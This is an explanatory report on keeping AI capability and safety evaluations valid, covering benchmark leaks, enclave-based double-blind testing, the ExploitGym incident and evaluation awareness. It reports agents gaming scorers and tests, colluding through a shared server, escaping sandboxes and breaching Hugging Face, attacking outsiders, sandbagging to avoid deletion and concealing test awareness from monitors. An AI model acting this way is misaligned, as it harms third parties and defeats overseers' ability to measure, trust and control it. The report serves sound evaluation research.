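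Even a perfect private twin may not reveal one effect of a leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo3 on copies of half the questions in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. On some benchmarks, scores rose by about 20% on both the questions it had seen and those it had not. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the model had become better at one style of question without gaining much general skill. Scores on a private twin in the same style would rise equally, so the evaluator would find no gap. To detect this effect, evaluators need some tasks that require the same skill in a different format.

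### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model gets 62 of 100 public questions right and 48 of 100 matched private ones. The gap of 14 points could come from a leak, or the private set may just happen to contain harder questions. The standard error measures how far luck of this kind typically moves a result. For the difference between the two scores, it is

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.48 × 0.52/100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

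The gap is two standard errors, barely significant at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to about 28 points. If the model always gets leaked questions right, a 14-point gap implies that 0.14/0.52, or about 27%, of the public questions leaked. But the interval is compatible with any share from under 1% to more than half.

The check would also often miss a real leak. If the true gap is 14 points, a comparison with 100 questions in each set will reach significance only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 200 questions in each set, and detecting a 5-point gap as reliably takes about 1,500. Asking the same questions repeatedly helps only a little, because it averages out variation in the model's answers but not chance differences between the questions in the two sets.

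Altering public questions makes better use of a small set. The evaluator rewords each question or changes its numbers, then compares the model's answers to the two versions. Because each question serves as its own control, differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out. Suppose the scores are again 62 and 48, with 16 questions that the model solves only in the original form and 2 that it solves only in the altered form. The standard error of the difference is then about 4 points instead of 7. Getting more precision from a small set matters for dangerous capability tests, where a single task may take an expert days to write.

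Testing a model on altered versions of the questions exposes pure memorisation very well. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a competition mathematics test. Up to 10 copies made little difference to scores, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero.

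These models, the largest of which had 344 million parameters, were too small to do the mathematics any other way. Olmo3, with 7 billion, gained as much on some benchmarks from reworded duplicates as from exact copies. A larger model trained on leaked questions may therefore do well on reworded variants too. Rewording may also accidentally make a question easier or harder, so people who have seen neither version should try both.

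### Searching for leaks that have already happened

A developer can search its training data for passages that share long runs of words with the test. This can identify the documents that leaked, which no check on the model alone can do. Outsiders can rarely run such a search. Only 9 of the 30 models examined in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* came with enough published information to judge the overlap.

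The search also misses rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for text with the same meaning instead of the same words. They used a program to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its content, picked out the pairs with the most similar numbers, and had a language model judge whether a sample of those pairs were duplicates. They searched only 1% of the data from Olmo3's first training stage, along with all the data from later stages, and found equivalents of 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. Some of these duplicates may not be leaks, since two people can independently write the same programming exercise, but they can inflate a score just as much.

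Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can try to infer whether it included a text from how confidently the model predicts that text. Braun reports that such methods do little better than chance in fair comparisons. Many of the published successes compared older texts with newer ones, which a program could tell apart without using the model. Braun instead looked for signs of familiarity in models' internal activity, but found none even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

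A more rigorous method checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. If it does, the model was almost certainly trained on the file containing them. This method cannot detect questions that leaked one at a time or in reworded form.

The last check, which OpenAI recommends, is to ask the model to recite details of a task before it tries to solve it. If the model can quote an unpublished detail of the official solution, it has had access to that solution. But it may have trained on the task even if it can't recite any details. Balloccu and colleagues note that some companies block output that closely matches training text, and that training on a question can improve a model's performance without enabling it to repeat the question.

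### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its solution. The human solutions had been public from the start. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699. It considered tracking such abilities an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

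The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some hidden tests required a particular function name that the problem description did not mention, and others checked for features it did not specify.

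That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model with no knowledge of the solutions is therefore unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best models were already close to that. The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so we can't assume that the other 362 are flawed at the same rate.

The flawed problems helped to reveal leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had perhaps appeared around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, but the effect on the score is the same.

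Telepathy experiments have a known chance level, and an unsolvable task comes close to giving a capability test one, because the success rate without a leak should be near zero. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* mentions that the research group Transluce caught Claude 3.5 "solving" broken hacking challenges with memorised answers. Evaluators could include a few broken tasks on purpose, although a success might also mean that the model had found a weakness in the scorer.

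OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recite test material from memory. It gave GPT-5 the solution to each problem and up to 15 turns to get the model under test to reveal what it knew. GPT-5 could have given away the answers, as Clever Hans's questioners did, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the solution. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI published examples without a rate for each model, so it is unclear how much this raised their scores.

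OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, where the same check found fewer and milder leaks and no model could reproduce a complete solution. OpenAI has been reporting scores on the public part of that benchmark, which will presumably become unreliable in the same way.

### Who can read the questions during a test

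Developers keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on their own servers, so an outside evaluator usually sends even unpublished questions there. Encryption protects the questions on the way, but ordinary servers have to decrypt them before the model can process them, and the developer can then read them.

Developers offer not to train on test prompts, but they could still store the prompts, and another team might later add them to a training set by mistake. A no-logging promise is stronger because the company agrees to keep no copies. Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that such promises and contracts have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. But an evaluator cannot see whether a copy remains in an error report or a backup, and a contract provides a remedy only if somebody discovers the breach.

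Safety testers often have to tell the developer about the test. Thousands of requests for harmful material would set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges approved channels with providers in advance. The developer then knows which traffic belongs to the test.

Evaluators could keep their questions from the developer by running the model on their own machines, but developers rarely hand over weights, which are expensive to produce and could be dangerous if stolen. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

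### The pilot of August 2026

Google DeepMind and four partners tested another solution in the summer of 2026. They put the model and the questions into a secure enclave, which is hardware that hides a computation's contents from the machine's owner and proves which code ran.

The proof depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and anybody can check the signatures against the manufacturer's certificates. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory. It also computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint. The chip signs the list of fingerprints to produce the attestation. Users compare this list with the fingerprints of the software they expect and send their data only if the two match.

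An attestation shows which software is running, but not that the software is safe. The software could copy the questions and send them to the developer, so each side also has to approve the other's code. To protect trade secrets in the code, Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of it, as long as a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions. For example, the hidden parts could add two tables of numbers but not open a network connection.

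Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which it had described as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and the cloud machine, which had a single NVIDIA H100 processor. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the exchange. The auditing institute AVERI ran one evaluation with AILuminate prompts from MLCommons' reserve, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Trask and colleagues give the procedure in seven steps:

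1. The developer prepares the model's weights and code, the evaluator prepares the questions and code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side requests the attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the sides exchange dummy versions of the model or test to develop against.
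5. Each side uploads its real material, with any secret code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's visible code, along with the proof that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and gives its approval.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side, or sides, they have agreed on.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either. Only AVERI decrypted them, and its staff graded them. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a score. Both sides had something they wanted to protect in the 2026 evaluation, whereas a similar arrangement OpenMined tried in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only the old public model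 GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset.

Trask and colleagues report a computing overhead of under 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements of the processor rather than on the pilot itself. Legal agreements and code review were the main burden.

The pilot did not fully meet its design. Gemini's code relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that all of it used approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Google publishes the expected fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild the system to confirm them because the process uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

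These gaps matter because an enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against its users, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer that was not supposed to see the questions. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see" the prompts, which is a little too strong. Google would probably have had to subvert its own systems deliberately to see them, whereas a no-logging promise can fail because somebody forgot to delete a file. The enclave is therefore a large improvement for preventing accidental leaks into training, but a smaller one for an evaluator who suspects the developer of bad faith. Using a different cloud provider, with independent verification, would help.

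An attestation of the software also doesn't show that the weights being tested are the ones customers use. A developer could upload a more cautious version of the model for the test. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* considered it feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running, so that an auditor could match it to the one evaluators tested.

It is also unclear how well the approach will work for dangerous capability evaluations. The pilot used a small model, but the largest models need many processors, all of which would have to be part of the protected system. In AILuminate, the model answers one question at a time, while in a hacking test it has tools and other computers to attack. The questions could leak through any connection to those computers.

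Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt a model that tampered with its own test environment, because the fingerprints would no longer match. But the enclave fingerprints the software as it loads, so it would need further checks to catch changes made during the test.

### Two meanings of "double-blind"

In the pilot, "double-blind" means that Google could not see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators could not see Google's weights. In a medical trial, it means that neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received the drug and who received a placebo. A drug trial could meet the pilot's definition even if everybody knew who had taken the drug, as long as the manufacturer could not read the questionnaire and the doctors did not know the drug's formula.

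The pilot did not by itself prevent Gemini from detecting that it was being tested. A series of prompts about weapons, self-harm and violent crime is a good sign of a test, and encrypting the machine's memory does not remove that sign. AVERI's staff also knew that the answers they were grading came from Gemini.

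## Keeping answers and scoring code out of reach during the test

Google's secure enclave protected questions in a test where the model could only reply to prompts. Many dangerous capability evaluations use an agent, which is a model running inside software that lets it take many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can find answers it never saw in training, so using brand-new questions doesn't prevent leakage if the agent can access the answers during the test.

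The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where Hamin and Edelman did their search, calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information that it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. A programmer fixing a bug, for instance, can't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet. Evaluators can't simply take away the agent's tools, because a hacking test without a command line would measure very little. But NIST, CAISI's parent agency, points out that the ability to run code also gives an agent many new, unintended ways to solve a task.

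### Where agents find answers

The most obvious place for a model to find answers during a test is the open web. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the contestant has to extract a secret string called a flag. Many of the challenges have walkthroughs online. In CAISI's logs, GPT-5 used online flags or walkthroughs to solve challenges three times, and o3 did so once.

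Evaluators cannot block web access when they are testing an agent's ability to find information online. BrowseComp, for example, asks agents for facts that are hard to find on the web. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), records that Anthropic's model recognised that it was being tested, worked out which test it was and decrypted the answers.

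Anthropic later ran a better search for such cases and corrected its scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists 11 problems that the model solved by unintended routes in its multi-agent runs. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved 8 of them, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that model solved only 5 on the second attempt. An agent that takes a shortcut may have been able to solve the problem without it, and the evaluator has to rerun the problem to find out. In single-agent runs, Anthropic just marked the flagged answers wrong, which avoids reruns but probably understates the model's ability slightly.

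Blocking only works for leaks that someone has identified. One early method of identifying them was to check for visits to Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) objects that a visit does not prove a leak, because a benchmark's page there may contain the questions without the answers. The check would also miss any answers posted elsewhere.

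Agents can also find answers in code repositories, because the repairs for SWE-bench Verified's tasks are public. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install packages, and on two tasks o3 used it to read a newer version of the code it had to repair. Agents can find later changes even without internet access, because a repository stores its own history, which may run past the date of the fault if evaluators copy it without trimming it. Claude Opus 4 found later changes this way, although CAISI saw no case in which it found the actual repair.

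Evaluators sometimes leave the answer in the test environment by accident. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file. Evaluators would have caught this if they had searched every file the agents could open for the solution before the test.

The scorer can also give credit for a wrong answer. On 5 of 498 SWE-bench tasks, o4-mini passed the tests without properly repairing the fault. In one case, it disabled the check that was failing. Other agents tried to rewrite the tests, but this never worked, because the scoring system restores the original test files before grading. This precaution takes little effort, but it doesn't help when the tests are too easy to satisfy.

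These successes were rare, but attempts are more common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates between 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds and found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats. A few false successes hardly change an average score, but they matter much more when evaluators want to know whether a model can do something at all, because a single success on the hardest task may decide the answer.

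Agents can also get answers from each other. If ten agents attempt the same task, each with a 30% chance of solving it alone, and the first to succeed tells the rest, there is about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that all ten succeed. An evaluator who thinks the attempts were independent will greatly overestimate the model's ability.

### The ExploitGym incident

The best-documented case of agents sharing information took place at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each ExploitGym task names a flaw in a target program and tests whether the agent can turn it into a working attack that captures a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against harmful cyber activity to measure the agents' full ability.

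Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them all use an internal server that stored software packages. The server did not keep its users apart, so an agent could see traces of what others had downloaded and leave entries for them to read.

Agents had been using this server to communicate for two months. OpenAI's technical report traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run was missing a file it needed for its task and left a note asking others to upload it. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator access.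 It rebuilt the server, removed the credentials that the agents had shared, and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident managers had not yet understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

The agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. That evening, an agent concluded that it could not solve its task, because the program discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to use. It asked for ideas in a part of the server that other agents could see. Within three hours, 53 agents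 had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 90% of the agents that used this shared area were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within an hour of the first post, one agent suggested how the benchmark generated its flags. Another captured a real flag, which confirmed the suggestion. The agents could then work out the flag for any task without attacking the target. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that this took the agents less than four hours. They relied partly on the benchmark's published paper, and the flags followed its default settings. Evaluators can avoid this weakness by generating flags at random for each run.

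The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had concluded from the same paper that the scorer would read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions, and reject any flag obtained by another route. They spent the next several days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

Some agents tried to replace their targets with easier versions, and others tried to interfere with the scoring or falsify their transcripts. An agent working alone could learn little about the scorer, which ran only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped. When agents shared a message board, some could submit early and leave a program running to report what the scorer did. One of these programs sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Isolating agents from one another therefore protects the scorer as well as the answers.

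On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used them and flaws in the platform to break into Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 agents took part. Among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that this was outside their task, and one declined for that reason. Another reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

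A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. METR found no sign that, by 13 July, the agents had discovered a general way past the imagined check.

### What the agents were looking for

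OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions to the tasks, but METR concludes that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

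These percentages are rough because METR did not check the classifications closely and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Of the 100 agents, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or earlier attempts. But METR's account fits better with what the agents already knew. They had the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer key would not have helped them much.

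The agents downloaded private test files belonging to CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and put an encrypted copy of one archive in a public dataset. So a benchmark's private questions can leak during someone else's test, even if its own testing is secure.

### Internet access and shared services

Cutting off the agent's internet access keeps it from finding walkthroughs and later versions of the code, and from harming outsiders. It also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. A model that is dangerous with a web browser may therefore look harmless in the test.

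The UK's AISI left internet access open to make a test more realistic, and ran the test 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, in late July 2026, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another problem was that one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

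The institute now plans to require a specific justification for internet access. A compromise is to give agents a fixed collection of web pages and software that the evaluator has checked in advance. This preserves some realism, but the agent can't look up anything the evaluator didn't think to include.

If access is too open, the evaluator will see agents visiting pages with solutions, and their scores will fall when those pages are blocked. Overly tight access will make agents fail because a file or package is missing, regardless of their ability, and they may start looking for a way out. The first message on OpenAI's server was a request for a missing file, so an offline environment needs to contain everything the task requires.

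The test environment also has to be completely offline. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the package server did, and the agents got out through it. An evaluator therefore has to check what each service available to the agent can connect to. OpenAI has since removed the package server from these environments. It now runs high-risk tests in separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions, so that one undiscovered flaw should not be enough to let an agent out.

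Giving every agent its own services prevents agents from communicating through shared ones. The main drawback is expense, since the evaluator may have to run thousands of copies of the same server. If the agents only need to install packages, a shared read-only server is cheaper, but evaluators would have to make sure that agents cannot leave traces in its logs or stored files.

Separation also makes the test somewhat less realistic, because companies already use models in teams and attackers could do the same. An evaluator who wants to measure teamwork can give each team an official communication channel and count the whole team as one attempt.

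Leaks between agents may show up as unexplained traffic, as they did before OpenAI's server failed, or as a sudden rise in success among agents that are supposed to be working separately. Evaluators also have to delete what earlier agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that agents from the earlier runs had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

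### Rules and impossible tasks

Telling agents what they may not do may not be enough to prevent much of this. ExploitGym's instructions said that agents must use the specified flaw and would fail if they used any other method, but many agents responded by trying to make their cheating look legitimate. The UK institute, by contrast, had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought such an instruction necessary.

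The best evidence that instructions can help comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident. OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, which encourage models to stay within bounds. The models broke into infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so we can't tell how much the instructions contributed.

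Rules also make a test less realistic. A criminal would not tell a model to stay within bounds, and a model told to do so may avoid methods it could use in a real attack. But if the rules are left unclear, it is harder to decide which successes count. When the UK institute asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood what was allowed. Clear rules make violations easier to recognise but may also encourage agents to hide them. Evaluators should state the limits of the task and still build the environment as if the agent will ignore them.

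Agents had more reason to break the rules in ExploitGym because many tasks had no legitimate solution. According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked with the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The lower estimate of 30% would mean about 270 impossible tasks, which is more than the 198 that no model had solved. Both figures could be right if agents had captured some flags without using the specified flaw, in which case some of the recorded successes were not genuine.

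Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, so each of those was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. This doesn't prove that agents discussed them because they were impossible. Some of the 198 may just be very difficult, and agents spend longer on difficult tasks. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Careful elicitation requires large budgets, so it also gives agents more time to find a leak.

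The UK institute had similar experiences. In some of its July runs, a faulty prompt led agents to treat going out of scope as the only way to solve the challenge, but other agents went out of scope even with correct instructions. In a separate test that the institute had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage.

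Impossible tasks can also cause problems during training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of unauthorised probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident. A model may therefore have learned before a test that attacking the environment can earn a reward when a task looks impossible.

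The surest way to remove impossible tasks is to keep only those that a person or program has solved in the intended way, in the same environment the agent will use. This is expensive, and it excludes problems that nobody has solved yet, which may best reveal a dangerous new ability. It also makes hacking tests less realistic, because real attackers have to work out which flaws they can use. Evaluators can test that skill by letting agents report that a task is impossible and giving them credit when they are right. METR found that agents almost never considered alerting a human, and a few noted that they had no way to do so.

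If no model ever solves a task, evaluators should check whether a solution exists, especially if agents keep spending their whole budgets on it. Planting a few broken tasks on purpose can expose memorised answers, but it also gives an agent a reason to attack the test. It is safer to use such tasks with small budgets and no network access, and to keep them out of long runs where many agents work at once.

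## Keeping the model from knowing that it is being tested

Even if an agent can't reach the answers, it may work out from the task that it is being tested. The instructions may mention a grader, or an opportunity to misbehave may look too convenient.

Concealing the test matters most in sabotage evaluations, where a model may behave well only because it noticed the test. In a hacking test, a working attack is evidence of skill whether or not the model recognised the test, as long as it did not cheat.

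A low score on a capability test may also be misleading, because the model may have sandbagged. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

A model may also behave worse when it knows it is being tested, because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated network, Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the challenge. But it also often considered that the network might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could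 be hurt, the attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

### Asking the model

One way to measure awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Of these, 413 came from tests of skills such as programming and hacking, or of conduct such as honesty. The other 333 came from ordinary use, including coding sessions and chats that people had shared. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the transcript's purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

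The researchers summarised each model's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

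Asking a model about tests may itself make it suspicious. An AUROC depends only on how the transcripts rank, so it does not change if suspicion rises equally for all of them. It does not correct for a question that raises suspicion more for some transcripts than for others.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind programming and office tasks from two benchmarks, it classified at most 5% of the transcripts as tests. When they asked where the same transcripts had originated, it classified at least 89% as tests. They therefore chose the questions separately for each model, by trying combinations from a list of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts. Using a fixed set of questions that earlier researchers had chosen for one model lowered the AUROC of some other models by up to 0.08.

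The judges' scores also depended on which model had written the transcript. Six models each judged real coding sessions by all six, and all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like. Its sessions averaged 0.41, compared with 0.53 for the GPT models' sessions and 0.60 for the Gemini models'. None of these sessions was a test, so the differences came mainly from the models' writing styles. Li and colleagues recommend comparing a model's test transcripts with ordinary transcripts from the same model family.

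Format can mislead in the same way. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the ordinary ones. A judge that called every chat a test and every agent session real would have an AUROC of about 0.60 without recognising anything about testing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much format can matter. On a standard set of transcripts, the best of 37 open models had an AUROC of 0.71. On a set where both tests and real requests appeared in benchmark style and in casual style, the best score fell to 0.62, and one model fell from 0.68 to 0.51, which is almost guessing.

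All of this assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that can recognise a test when asked also may not notice one unprompted. O'Brien reports the UK institute's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

### Reading the model's reasoning

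Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search that reasoning for remarks about being tested. This catches suspicions that the model raises without being asked, in the same runs that produce the results.

OpenAI reports that 99.6% of GPT-5.5's answers were correct in an Apollo Research test where high scores seemed to threaten the model's release. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model not to sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this kind. But it sometimes referred to the test as a "sandbagging/deception eval" in its reasoning, and signs of test awareness appeared in 52% of the samples with an incentive to fail and in none of the samples without one.

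The incentive therefore seems to have revealed the test to the model. A message implying that a model will suffer for doing well is unusual in ordinary work, but evaluators can't test for sandbagging without giving the model a reason to sandbag. The result shows that GPT-5.5 knew the answers and gave them, but not what it would do if it believed the threat.

Awareness rates are also hard to compare between reports, because each rate applies only to the model, tests and settings it was measured with. Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5 is 22.1% in the model's own system card, 43% for a version of the model in the GPT-5.6 card, and 27.7% at one reasoning setting in the Astra card.

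GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with the 43% cited above, but OpenAI relays Apollo's caveat that the model may have been less aware of being tested or its awareness may have been less visible. When GPT-5.6 Sol did seem to recognise a test, it often misunderstood the purpose. On one sandbagging assessment, it was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. A model trying to please its evaluators may therefore change its behaviour in a direction they did not expect.

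Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models, and that it had more control over the reasoning it did write. In one test, it wrote disproportionately less after learning that a monitor would read its reasoning. Even so, it mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Transformer points out that Astra may have recognized tests more often than this, because it puts less into words than its predecessors did.

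Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would normally look like a large improvement.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of an Anthropic model. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. Anthropic similarly withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing somebody for a crime, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic expected that in other runs it had recognised them without saying so.

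Declining to draw a conclusion is better than publishing a reassuring number that means little. But it leaves whoever decides whether to release the model with less evidence, so evaluators should still publish what they observed and explain why they drew no conclusion.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for a pattern that differs between tests and real use. A program that measures such a pattern is called a probe.

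Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, then measured where other prompts lay along it. The probe separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best point in each model.

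The correlation between the probe's readings and what the models wrote was weak, never exceeding 0.19, and for four of the six models a randomly chosen direction did at least as well. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness of being tested. The models may have recognised tests without saying so, but the probe may also have been detecting something else about the prompts, since benchmark questions and chats differ in many ways besides their purpose.

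Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that Anthropic used probes and a tool that translates activations into words to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found it at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that appeared in the written reasoning. If those figures are right, searching the reasoning alone would have missed most of the awareness. But the translation may be wrong, and there is no independent record of what the model recognised to check it against. Outsiders usually can't repeat the measurement because they have no access to the activations.

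### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of whether a model detects a test, whether its behaviour changes, and how far researchers can alter that behaviour by intervening on the model's internals. Only one of 15 correlations between these measures was significant, so a single awareness score is a poor guide to how much awareness affects behaviour.

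They also gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. The figure fell to 13.2% when the introduction stated that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Perhaps both introductions made the request seem more serious. An evaluator who had tried only the first might have mistaken the drop for an effect of being tested.

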